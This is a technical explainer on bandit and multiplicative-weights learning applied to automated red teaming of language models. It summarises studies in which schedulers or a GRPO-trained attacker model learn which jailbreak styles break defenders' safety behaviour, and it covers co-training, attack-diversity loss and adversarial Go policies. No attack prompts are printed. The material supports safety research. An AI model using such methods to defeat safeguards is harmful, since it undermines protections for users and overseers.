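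For short runs, the experiments are more informative than the bounds. With fixed success rates, Zimmert and Seldin found that Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by a lower-variance version of Tsallis-INF. UCB and Exp3 had much higher regret, at roughly the same level, even though their guarantees differ.

### Scheduling attacks on language models

Automated red teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make a language model respond unsafely, is a practical example of bandit feedback. The attack types are styles of conversation, and an automated judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. Several recent tools choose between styles based on past success, but the three described here use bandit rules other than multiplicative weights.

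Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, compared four schedulers for a competition in which teams attacked AI coding assistants. Round-robin cycles through the attack types regardless of results. Epsilon-greedy uses the type with the best record, except that with probability ε, here 0.3, it picks at random. The other two were UCB with c = 2 and Thompson sampling. In each test, the team first spent 200 trials on round-robin probing and then gave the scheduler another 200. The success rates in the second stage, against three models released in 2024, were as follows:

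| Model attacked | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29% | 57% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 78% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80% | 85% | 87.5% | 87% |

The round-robin figure for LLaMA is probably too low. The successes listed for the seven attack types add up to 164 out of 200, or 82%, not the reported total of 156. That leaves the adaptive rules only two or three points ahead, which could easily be chance with 200 trials each. Most attack types worked at similar rates on this model, so there was little to gain from choosing between them.

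Against Claude, the adaptive rules did at least about twice as well as round-robin, a difference far too large to be chance. Thompson sampling's five-point lead over UCB is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that Thompson sampling is better.

The schedulers also differed in how evenly they spread their attempts across attack types. Against LLaMA, epsilon-greedy used one attack type in 147 of its 200 trials. Thompson sampling used the same type 121 times and never used two of the others, while UCB used no type more than 57 times. Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition, partly to keep a variety of attacks in use.

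UCB probably spread its choices evenly largely because c was set to 2. After 200 probing trials over seven types, each type's bonus is about 0.86, more than twice the difference between the best and worst success rates in the round-robin test. A smaller c would have made UCB concentrate sooner. The effect was stronger at a second level of the system, where a separate scheduler chose among ten conversation topics. UCB chose almost evenly among them, and the team used epsilon-greedy there instead.

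Cesa-Bianchi reports in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that epsilon-greedy almost always performs best in practice when optimally tuned, but is quite sensitive to bad tuning. The tuned version lowers ε in proportion to 1/t and needs a lower bound on the gap between the two best options. With a constant ε of 0.3, epsilon-greedy keeps choosing at random in 30% of trials.

In the competition's second tournament, the UCB scheduler made 200 attacks on each of five anonymous defenders, with success rates from 15.5% to 66%. Against three of them, the attack type it used most was not the most successful. Against the first defender, it used one type 111 times with a success rate of 25.2% and another 69 times with a success rate of 43.5%. One possible reason is that the scheduler learned from the team's own judges, while these success rates follow the organisers' guidelines. In a held-out test, the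 judge for malicious code had missed a quarter of the real successes, and about 12% of the successes it reported were false. A bandit rule maximises the payoff it observes, so such errors affect which attack it favours.

The defenders changed between tournaments. The team's average success rate fell from 34.93% in the second tournament to 12.29% in the third, a drop Horal and colleagues attribute to more resilient defenders. UCB's logarithmic guarantee would apply within a single tournament at most, and only if the defenders did not change during it.

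*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) chooses among ten attack styles, each with its own fine-tuned prompt generator. Its main selection rule is UCB with c = √2, and the alternative is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. On a standard set of harmful requests, epsilon-greedy had the higher success rate against five of six target models with one attempt per request. With ten attempts, UCB was ahead on three models, tied on two and behind on one. Against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy succeeded on 36.6% of requests with one attempt and 85.6% with ten, while UCB succeeded on 29.8% and 93.3%.

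The ten-attempt measure counts a request as a success if any of the ten attempts works, whereas regret is based on total payoff. The ten-attempt measure favours variety because, after one style fails on a request, trying a different one may be more useful than repeating it, even if the new style has a lower average success rate. Ziakas and colleagues also measured success by the absence of refusal phrases, while the bandit learned from a separate safety classifier, so the scores don't simply reflect how well the adversary learned to satisfy that classifier.

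Keeping a separate weight for every option becomes impractical when the options are combinations. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) choose from more than 8 trillion possible instructions for an attacking model. They use Neural Thompson Sampling, in which a small neural network predicts how well an instruction will work and how uncertain that prediction is. In each trial, the network scores 500 randomly chosen candidates. Over 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random selection succeeded 8.8% of the time, a version of their method that explored heavily succeeded 15.5% of the time, and one that mostly exploited past successes succeeded 45.0% of the time. The network can learn from relatively few trials because it generalises from each result to similar instructions. Exp3 would have to learn about each instruction separately,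 and 10,000 trials would leave almost all of them untried.

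## A language-model attacker trained against frozen and updated defenders

The schedulers described so far choose among predefined attack styles. Another approach is to train a language model to write the attacks, raising the probability of those that succeed. The model's parameters, rather than a list of weights, then determine how likely each attack is, and the possible attacks are all the texts the model could write. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained such an attacker against a frozen defender and against defenders that kept learning, and recorded how varied its attacks remained.

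### The training loop

The attacker is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the defender is the smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct, and the judge is a classifier built for HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models. In each iteration, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, or 1,536 in total. The defender answers them, and the judge marks each attack as a success (1) or a failure (0). This mark is the attacker's only reward, with no bonus for attacks that are new or different.

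The training rule is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attack with the others written for the same request. If r_i is the attack's mark, r̄ the average mark of the 16, and σ their standard deviation, the attack's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ.

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the wording of attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the wording of the others less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)

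Tava ran three versions of the experiment, or arms, for 24 iterations each, starting from the same untrained models and the same random seed. In the frozen arm, the defender never changes. In the co-trained arm, the defender trains after every second iteration to prefer a short refusal to the answers that successful attacks drew from it. The half-rate arm is the same as the co-trained arm, except that the attacker's learning rate is halved. The defender is therefore a frozen learner in the first arm and a fixed-rule learner in the other two.

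### How diversity changed

After every iteration, the attacker also writes eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it does not train on. Another model, the encoder, turns each attack into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar texts have similar numbers. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between the embeddings of two attacks on request b after iteration u. (The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.) Attack diversity retention, or ADR, compares the sum of these distances over all requests with the same sum for the untrained attacker:

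ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0).

An ADR of 1 means that attacks on the same request are as spread out as before training, and 0.5 means that half of the spread is gone. The results were as follows, with success rates measured against the untrained defender in every arm:

| | Frozen | Co-trained | Half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
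| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Success rate at iteration 12 | 61% | 50% | 16% |
| Success rate at iteration 24 | 67% | 84% | 53% |

The attacker trained against the frozen defender lost half of its diversity in 12 iterations, while the one trained against the updated defender lost about a tenth. By iteration 24, the two were almost equally diverse. Updating the defender seems to have delayed this loss by about six iterations without preventing it. Each update took only about 12 optimiser steps and used at most 64 successful attacks, so heavier training might have had a different effect.

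The attacker sometimes achieved high success without losing diversity. In the co-trained arm, ADR rose to 1.14 at iteration 7 before it fell. At iteration 8, the attacker could break the untrained defender on 92% of requests within eight attempts, and its attacks were still more varied than at the start.

The half-rate attacker kept the most diversity partly because it had learned less. At checkpoints where 40–60% of its attacks succeeded, its ADR was 0.71–0.75. At similar success rates, ADR was 0.64–0.68 in the frozen arm and 0.87–0.93 in the co-trained arm. These comparisons use only a few checkpoints each.

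Surprisingly, the frozen arm's attacker ended with a lower success rate against the untrained defender than the co-trained attacker did (67% versus 84%), even though it had trained against that defender throughout. It therefore had not found the best response to its own target, which multiplicative weights with exact scoring would have approached. One run per arm is too few to establish that training against a changing defender helps.

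### What the attacks had in common

The attackers increasingly began their attacks with the same four words. In the frozen arm, the most common opening's share of training attacks rose from 26% at iteration 1 to 80–92% over iterations 21 to 24. Over those later iterations, the share was 83–88% in the co-trained arm and 62–77% in the half-rate arm.

The attacker had nearly stopped using other openings, even though they still worked. Over the last six iterations in the frozen arm, 47% of attacks with other openings succeeded, compared with 60% of attacks with the common opening.

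Tava also tested whether resembling an earlier success makes an attack more likely to succeed. It matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request in the previous iteration. Over iterations 2 to 12, new attacks were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if that neighbour had succeeded than if it had failed. This winner-neighbour advantage was nearly the same in all three arms. Because the comparison is made within each request, differences in difficulty between requests don't alone explain the advantage.

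If the defender's updates had blocked the attacks that had just worked, the advantage should have shrunk after each update. In the co-trained arm, it was 1.4 points larger after updates than between them, with an uncertainty interval of −2.6 to 5.3 points. The updates therefore left most of the old advantage in place.

From the first iteration, successful attacks were also more alike than valid attacks in general. The average distance between two successes on the same request was 70–93% of that between any two valid attacks on it. A rule that favours successes will therefore tend to narrow what the attacker writes, even if the defender stays the same. Tava considers this the most likely cause of the narrowing.

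Some of the decline in ADR comes from attacks getting longer. Their average length grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418, depending on the arm, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Adjusting for length raises the final ADR to 0.57 in the frozen arm, 0.68 in the co-trained arm and 0.84 in the half-rate arm, so length could account for about half of the decline in the half-rate arm. Tava found little sign that randomly selecting attacks for each update caused the narrowing, since the selected attacks were about as varied as the rest.

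### From policy gradients to multiplicative weights

One opening took over, much as one attack comes to dominate a finite list under multiplicative weights. The similarity has a mathematical basis, although GRPO is a different update rule.

Suppose an attacker has N attack types and a parameter θ_i for each. It uses type i with probability

p_i = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_1) + … + exp(θ_N)).

This is called a softmax policy. If type i has payoff g_i, the expected payoff is m = Σ p_i g_i, and its derivative with respect to θ_i is p_i(g_i − m). The ordinary policy gradient changes each parameter in proportion to its derivative. The factor p_i makes it slow to adopt rare attacks. If two types have payoffs equally far above m, and the attacker uses one 50% of the time and the other 1%, the first type's parameter grows 50 times as fast.

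The natural policy gradient removes this factor. It measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, rather than the parameters, and to do so it multiplies the derivatives by the inverse of a matrix F, the Fisher information. For a softmax policy, F has p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere. Row i of F times the list of payoffs is

p_i g_i − p_i Σ p_j g_j = p_i(g_i − m),

which is the ordinary derivative. Undoing the multiplication by F therefore gives back the payoffs, up to a constant shared by all types. (F has no exact inverse for this reason, and the method uses a pseudoinverse.) The step adds ηg_i to θ_i, which multiplies p_i by exp(ηg_i) before rescaling. The shared constant cancels. The result is exactly the multiplicative-weights update.

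*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives this result for problems with many situations, where the policy has separate probabilities for each. The payoff is an action's advantage over the policy's average. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes the update with either advantages or raw values, since subtracting the same baseline from every option doesn't change the result. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that with very large steps, the update approaches a greedy choice of the best current option.

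Tava doesn't draw this connection, and it describes the experiment only by analogy. GRPO follows an ordinary gradient, not a natural one. It updates only on the attacks it sampled, and because attacks share the attacker's parameters, making one more likely also changes the probability of similar ones. GRPO also rescales the payoffs by dividing by σ. A lone success among 16 attempts has an advantage of about +3.9, compared with +1 for a success when half the group succeeds.

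GRPO also limits each step by clipping. Once an update has raised the probability of a word in a successful attack by more than 20%, GRPO stops rewarding further increases. Clipping comes from an older method, PPO. *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) reviews looser links between PPO and exponential weights. GRPO also penalizes the attacker for drifting from the original model, but the penalty's weight is only 0.005. With a finite list of attacks and raw success rates as payoffs, such a penalty would still allow a ten-point lead in success rate to multiply the odds of one attack over another by e^20, or nearly 500 million.

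The analogy explains why an opening that works only 13 points better can take over almost completely. If the analogy holds, halving the learning rate should also double the time needed. The half-rate attacker's success rate at iteration 24 was 53%, close to the co-trained attacker's 50% at iteration 12, but its ADR was much lower, at 0.705 compared with 0.891.

Multiplicative weights fits less well for broad families of attack. Under multiplicative weights with exact scoring, a family with above-average success gains share in the next round. In three earlier runs that Tava reanalysed, the correlation between a family's overrepresentation among successes and its growth in the next iteration was close to zero (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). The correlation was higher in the new arms, between 0.30 and 0.65, but each arm had only one run.

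### Why the frozen arm alternated between two families

An automated labelling system assigned each attack to one of seven families. Late in the co-trained run, hypothetical framing accounted for about 60% of the attacks on the 26 test requests. In the frozen-defender arm, the most common family alternated between hypothetical framing and format transformation.

A multiplicative-weights attacker with exact scoring can't cycle against a frozen learner, because the attacker's expected payoff never falls. The alternation also isn't a cycle between two adapting sides, since the defender never changed. Tava doesn't explain the alternation, which could have several causes.

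The two families may have been about equally successful. If so, their relative probabilities would have drifted randomly with the sampled attacks, as the weights of tied attack types do under noisy scoring. Sampling error alone could also have changed which family appeared most common from one check to the next. Each check used 208 attacks, so a share of 40% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, or more if attacks on the same request tend to share a family.

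The families' success rates may also have changed during training. In the earlier examples, an attack type is a fixed procedure, such as rotating a picture. Here, a family covers whatever the attacker currently writes in that style, and the attacker may get better at one style with practice, so payoffs can change even when the defender is frozen.

The labels could also be responsible. The system gives each attack the label whose description has the closest embedding, even if the attack combines several styles, so a small change in wording can move many similar attacks from one family to the other. This explanation seems quite plausible because a single opening accounted for at least 80% of the frozen arm's training attacks in the last four iterations. But the most common opening could also have changed from one iteration to the next.

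An experimenter could separate these explanations by saving attacks from both families at several iterations and scoring them many times against the frozen defender. Success rates that are equal between families and stable across iterations would suggest drift or labelling, while changing rates would suggest practice.

### How much one run per arm can show

Each arm was run only once, and runs vary a lot at first. The frozen and co-trained arms had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their ADRs differed by 0.16 at that point.

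*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three earlier runs of the same co-training set-up with different seeds. Including the new run, the four runs with an updated defender had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.89 at iteration 12. The frozen arm's ADR of 0.496 is 0.27 below their mean of 0.76, a smaller gap than the 0.40 between the two arms of the new experiment. If results follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, a gap of at least 0.27 would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence that a frozen defender speeds up narrowing is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

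The evidence that training narrows the attacks is stronger. The three earlier runs ended with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, although Tava decided when to stop them after seeing interim results. The runs differed more in what the attacker narrowed to. Hypothetical framing made up 79% of successful attacks at the end of one run and 32% at the end of another. In one run, the mix of attack families became more balanced while attacks within each family grew more alike, so attacks can lose variety even when their labels are evenly spread.

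Before the experiment, Tava specified two measures, the change in ADR by iteration 12 and the slope of ADR from iteration 3 to 12. Tava extended the experiment to 24 iterations after those results were known, so the extension is exploratory. The winner-neighbour advantage, the common opening and the comparisons at similar success rates are also exploratory, and Tava did not correct for the number of comparisons.

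A single classifier labeled attacks as successful, without a human check, and a single encoder measured diversity. Some attacks could therefore have an advantage because of the classifier's biases as well as a weakness in the defender. The causal link is also untested, because Tava did not measure whether an update makes a given successful attack more likely and did not run an arm with a different reward.

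### Earlier co-training and rewards for diversity

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, had already reported that GRPO narrows the range of attacks during co-training. Their attacker's reward was richer than Tava's, combining a graded score for the defender's answer with a score for whether the attack prompt was coherent, stayed on topic and followed an assigned strategy. The attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings, so pass-or-fail rewards aren't the only cause of narrow attacks.

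The defender that trained against this attacker improved unevenly. Attacks from HarmBench succeeded against it 4.7% of the time, down from 18.8%, while those from a collection of older, differently styled jailbreaks succeeded 24.0% of the time, down from 39.3%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the narrow range of attacks used in training may explain the difference.

They also tried to restore diversity by controlling token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1. A bonus for higher entropy raised the average embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second method, which rebalances updates to keep entropy stable, left the distance at 0.30 and the success rate at 83.8%. They read samples of the attacks and found that neither method had produced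 substantially different strategies.

A standard identity helps explain why. If every text belongs to one attack type, then

entropy of texts = entropy of types + average entropy of wording within a type.

An attacker can earn a bonus for the left-hand side by varying its wording while always using the same attack type. It can't earn a bonus on the entropy of the types this way. Suppose the attacker in the running image example maximises its success rate plus 0.1 times the entropy of its attack-type shares. The best shares are then proportional to exp(success rate / 0.1). The share of noise attacks settles at 64% instead of 100%, and the expected success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.445.

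That remedy needs a list of types. For free-form text, one option is to reward an attack for how much it differs from earlier ones. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines such a reward with a varied set of goals. Each goal has its own success criteria, and the attacker trains to pursue whichever goal it is given, so part of the variety comes from the assigned goals and does not depend on which attacks the attacker tends to produce. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly propose rewarding new strategies, training with several instructions, and training against a varied pool of defenders.

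When the reward is based on embedding distance, an attacker could also raise its diversity score by writing shorter texts. In Tava's earlier study, the shortest attacks were 15–35% further apart than the longest before any training. A useful test of any such reward is to check whether people reading the attacks find the strategies different, and whether the attacks still succeed as often.

### Overfitting to the sample, the judge and the target

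An adversary is overfitted when its success depends on the particular sample, judge or learner it was tuned on. A narrow attacker isn't necessarily overfitted. The strongest attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, which could hold a conversation over several turns, succeeded about 90% of the time against GPT-4.1, its training target, and between 82% and 93% of the time against three models it wasn't trained against.

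An adversary can overfit to its sample without any training. Suppose it tries 20 attack types 50 times each, and every type has a true success rate of 30%. Each type's number of successes has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 3.2. The highest of the 20 counts is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is 21 successes, or 42%. The chance that at least one type reaches 40% is 83%. If the adversary tries the best-scoring type another 50 times, its expected success rate is still 30%. With 500 tries per type, the best score would average about 34%.

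Reweighting can turn this luck into a strong preference, as it did with two tied types. For 20 types and 50 rounds, the learning rate with the best worst-case guarantee is about 0.69, which gives a type with 21 successes about 64 times the weight of a type with 15. The remedy is to retest the favoured type on samples that weren't used to choose it. Tava's attackers were tested on requests they had not trained on, which gives some protection, but the final held-out test sets have not yet been scored.

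Retesting doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistakes every time. Suppose one attack truly succeeds 30% of the time and another 25%, but the judge also counts 10% of the second attack's failures as successes. The second attack then scores 32.5%, so multiplicative weights will converge on it, and playing more rounds won't correct the error. Checking success with a different method can expose the error. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) measures success differently at test time than in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score attacks in training and the HarmBench classifier to evaluate them afterwards. Tava used the HarmBench classifier for both training and evaluation.

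An adversary can also overfit to its target, so that it succeeds against that learner but not against another. *GPT-Red* (2026), on an attacking model trained through self-play, describes a recent case in which attacks from an early training run did not always transfer well to other defenders. The clearest example is an older one from the board game Go.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It had learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late. The adversary lost to amateurs because it played poorly against opponents without this weakness.

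An earlier adversary by the same team was even more specialised. It tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The ring attack was less specific to one program. Without further training, the adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But human experts who learned the attack beat several different programs with it. The other programs therefore shared KataGo's weakness, although the adversary had learned to exploit it in a way that worked mainly against KataGo.

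KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the original adversary never beat the updated version. After further training against that version, the adversary won 92% of games with a only slightly changed attack. This further training used 8% as much computation as the defence.

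Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender, KataGo, and training the adversary for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, but the last adversary, trained against the final defender, won 42% of games even when KataGo examined over 65,000 positions per move. A separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the defender's training computation and won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence had made attacks harder. Learning to stop a fixed adversary took little computation throughout. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, which limited how many different attacks the defender could learn from.

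## Matching pennies when both sides reweight

In the Go experiments, one side trained while the other stayed frozen, and then they swapped. If both sides adapt after every round, neither has a fixed target. The smallest game that shows this has two attack types, A and B, and a learner that can guard against only one at a time. An attack succeeds if the learner is guarding against the other one. This is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ.

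The adversary gets 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the learner gets the reverse. The payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing how either side should play. At the only Nash equilibrium, each side chooses between its two options with equal probability, and half of the attacks succeed.

### The first eight rounds

Let p be the probability that the adversary uses attack A, and q the probability that the learner guards against A. Attack A succeeds with probability 1 − q and attack B with probability q. The weights are easiest to track as log-odds, a = ln[p/(1 − p)] and b = ln[q/(1 − q)]. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and large positive or negative log-odds correspond to probabilities near 1 or 0.

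Multiplying each weight by exp(η × payoff) adds η times the difference between the two payoffs to the log-odds. In each round, therefore,

a changes by η(1 − 2q), and b changes by η(2p − 1).

The adversary moves towards A whenever the learner guards A less than half of the time. The learner moves towards guarding A whenever the adversary uses A more than half of the time. Suppose that they start at p = 0.73 and q = 0.5, with η = 1 to make the movement easy to see:

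| Rounds completed | p (attack A) | q (guard A) | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.730 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.613 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.715 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.811 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 0.793 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.192 | 0.719 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.133 | 0.580 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.116 | 0.399 | 0.42 |

In the first round, both attacks work equally well, so p doesn't change. But the adversary is using A most of the time, so the learner guards A more, which makes A the worse attack. The adversary then shifts towards B. When p falls past 0.5, the learner is still guarding A about 80% of the time, so p keeps falling. The learner overshoots in the same way a few rounds later, because the adversary is using B almost 90% of the time when q passes 0.5.

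After eight rounds, p is 0.38 from its equilibrium value, up from 0.23 at the start. After 17 rounds, the weights have completed a full cycle and p is 0.97.

None of this happens when the learner is frozen. If q stays at 0.4, a rises by 0.2 each round. From the same start, p reaches 0.93 after eight rounds and 0.99 after 20, and the success rate rises steadily towards 0.6.

### Why average play converges

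The strategies in the table move away from equilibrium, but their averages approach it in the long run. This happens because, in every finite zero-sum game, if both sides have small regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. This theorem is part of the method for approximately solving games that Freund and Schapire present in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

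Let u(x, y) be the adversary's expected payoff when it plays mixture x and the learner plays mixture y. Write x̄ and ȳ for the two sides' average strategies over T rounds, and U for the adversary's average payoff over those rounds. Because u is linear in each mixture, an attack type used throughout would have averaged exactly what it earns against ȳ. The adversary's regret R_A therefore satisfies

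max_x u(x, ȳ) − U = R_A / T.

The learner wants the payoff to be low, so its regret R_L satisfies

U − min_y u(x̄, y) = R_L / T.

Adding the two lines removes U:

max_x u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y) = (R_A + R_L) / T.

The payoff when both sides play their average strategies, u(x̄, ȳ), lies between the two terms on the left, so neither side can gain more than (R_A + R_L)/T by switching strategies while the other does not. The value of the game also lies between these terms, so each average strategy guarantees its side a payoff within (R_A + R_L)/T of the value.

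For two options and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound for multiplicative weights is 18.6 successes per side at the best learning rate. Adding the two sides' bounds gives an error of at most 37.2/1,000, or about 0.037. An adversary that uses its average mixture therefore succeeds at least 46% of the time, whatever the learner does.

In Freund and Schapire's 1996 proof of the minmax theorem, only one side reweights. The other side sees the resulting mixture each round and plays a best response to it. Its regret can't be positive, because no fixed option does better than the best response in any round. The error is then at most the reweighting side's regret divided by T, or about 0.019 in the example.

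The theorem holds for any learning method, not just multiplicative weights, as long as each side's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds (MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, 2023). The result also follows from the joint record of play. If neither side could have gained more than ε per round by committing to a single option, the record is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, the two sides' separate averages then form a Nash equilibrium with an error of at most 2ε, which is again the sum of the two regrets.

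Outside zero-sum games, small regret guarantees much less. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a result that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of options that are always worse than some alternative. A learner that loses accuracy on ordinary pictures by guarding against attacks isn't strictly playing a zero-sum game either. But if that loss depends only on what the learner guards, adding the same amount to the adversary's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either side's incentives, so the zero-sum guarantees still apply.

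In matching pennies, the log-odds also give the averages directly. Adding up the changes in a over T rounds gives

average q = 1/2 − [a(T) − a(0)] / (2ηT).

The adversary's log-odds, a, are a running total of the learner's departures from guarding both attacks equally. If a swings back and forth, these departures cancel. The average of q approaches 0.5 as long as a grows more slowly than T, even if q itself is rarely near 0.5. Likewise, the average of p approaches 0.5 as long as b grows more slowly than T.

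### Cycles in continuous time

The reason the play itself doesn't settle is clearest in continuous time, where the steps are infinitely small and the weights follow the replicator equation.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all types of x*_i × ln(x*_i / x_i), measures how far the adversary's strategy x is from its equilibrium strategy x*. It is zero when the two strategies are equal and grows without limit as x's probability on any type that x* uses approaches zero.

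Under the replicator equation, ln x_i changes at a rate of η times the difference between type i's payoff and the adversary's current average payoff. The adversary's divergence therefore changes at the rate η[u(x, y) − u(x*, y)]. By the same reasoning, the learner's divergence changes at the rate η[u(x, y*) − u(x, y)], where y* is its equilibrium strategy. The sum of the two divergences changes at the rate

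η[u(x, y*) − u(x*, y)].

Suppose that the equilibrium is interior, meaning that both sides use all of their options. Every attack type must then do equally well against y*, since otherwise the adversary would drop the worse ones. So u(x, y*) equals the value of the game for any x, and likewise u(x*, y) equals the value for any y. The difference is zero and the summed divergence never changes. (If the two sides have different learning rates, the constant quantity is the sum of each divergence divided by its own learning rate.)

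The two sides can therefore never reach equilibrium unless they start there. In matching pennies, a constant sum means that the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is constant, so play follows a closed loop. From p = 0.73 and q = 0.5, p would swing between 0.73 and 0.27 forever. At η = 1, each circuit would take about 13 units of time, where one unit corresponds to one round.

With more options, the constant sum confines play to a surface, where the path may be complicated. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that almost every path still returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Their proof uses the differences between the options' total payoffs. How fast one side's differences change depends only on the other side's strategy, so a cloud of starting points may change shape but keeps the same volume. The constant sum keeps the cloud within a bounded region. By a theorem of Poincaré,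 almost every path in a bounded system that preserves volume keeps coming back near its start.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove this recurrence for a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. Each rule chooses the strategy with the highest total payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few options, and the two sides can use different penalties. Recurrence also occurs in networks of players whose pairwise games are zero-sum, if there is an interior equilibrium.

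Regret gives no warning of the cycling, since the two sides keep circling even though each has constant regret in continuous time.

If there is no interior equilibrium, u(x, y*) can be below the value and u(x*, y) above it, so the summed divergence falls. For example, a third attack type might succeed 30% of the time whatever the learner guards. The adversary doesn't use it at equilibrium, because mixing A and B guarantees 50%. Its share therefore dies out, and A and B then keep cycling as before. Play converges completely only if the game has a single equilibrium and each side uses just one option in it. This would happen, for example, if attack A did better than B even when guarded, so that the adversary always used A and the learner always guarded it.

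### Outward drift in discrete rounds

Real updates happen in rounds, and each round moves play to a wider loop, whatever the learning rate. With a on one axis and b on the other, each continuous-time loop is a convex curve around the equilibrium. A round of multiplicative weights is a straight step along the tangent to that curve, so it always ends outside the curve. In the example, the summed divergence rises from 0.12 to 0.47 over the eight rounds.

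Close to equilibrium, each round multiplies a² + b² by 1 + η²/4, so a smaller η slows the drift away from equilibrium but doesn't reverse it. At η = 1, the distance √(a² + b²) grows by about 12% per round. At η = 0.1, it grows by about 0.12% per round and takes over 500 rounds to double.

The learning rate that minimises the regret bound for a run of T rounds is η = √(8 ln 2 / T). At this rate, the distance roughly doubles over the run, whatever T is. For 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.074. If the adversary starts at p = 0.55 and the learner at q = 0.5, play cycles about six times, and by the end p swings between about 0.40 and 0.60. The formula for average play still puts both averages within half a percentage point of 50%. The theorem's guarantee of 0.037 is quite loose here.

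Bailey and Piliouras prove the general result in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018). In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the summed divergence doesn't fall in discrete time, and play moves away from the equilibrium towards the boundary, where at least one option has a probability near zero. If there is no interior equilibrium, the probabilities of options that no equilibrium uses fall towards zero, and play among the remaining options still moves outward. This holds even if the two sides use different learning rates or the rates fall over time. Play therefore moves away from the same strategies that its averages approach. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* describes the round-by-round path as a spiral.

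Cheung and Piliouras show in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) that in almost all zero-sum games, play does not even stay within a reasonable distance of the equilibrium. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* simulates a larger game than matching pennies, a random one with ten options per side, using η = 0.1. The plain rule fails to converge, while an optimistic variant that also uses the payoffs from two rounds ago converges slowly.

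Each circuit takes longer than the last because it is wider. Once the swings are large, every quarter turn adds about η to the peak log-odds. At η = 1, the log-odds reach a little over 40 by round 1,000, and the adversary then uses one attack type almost exclusively for about 80 rounds before switching to the other. Even then, the average of q is within about 0.02 of one half, because the peak log-odds grow only like √T.

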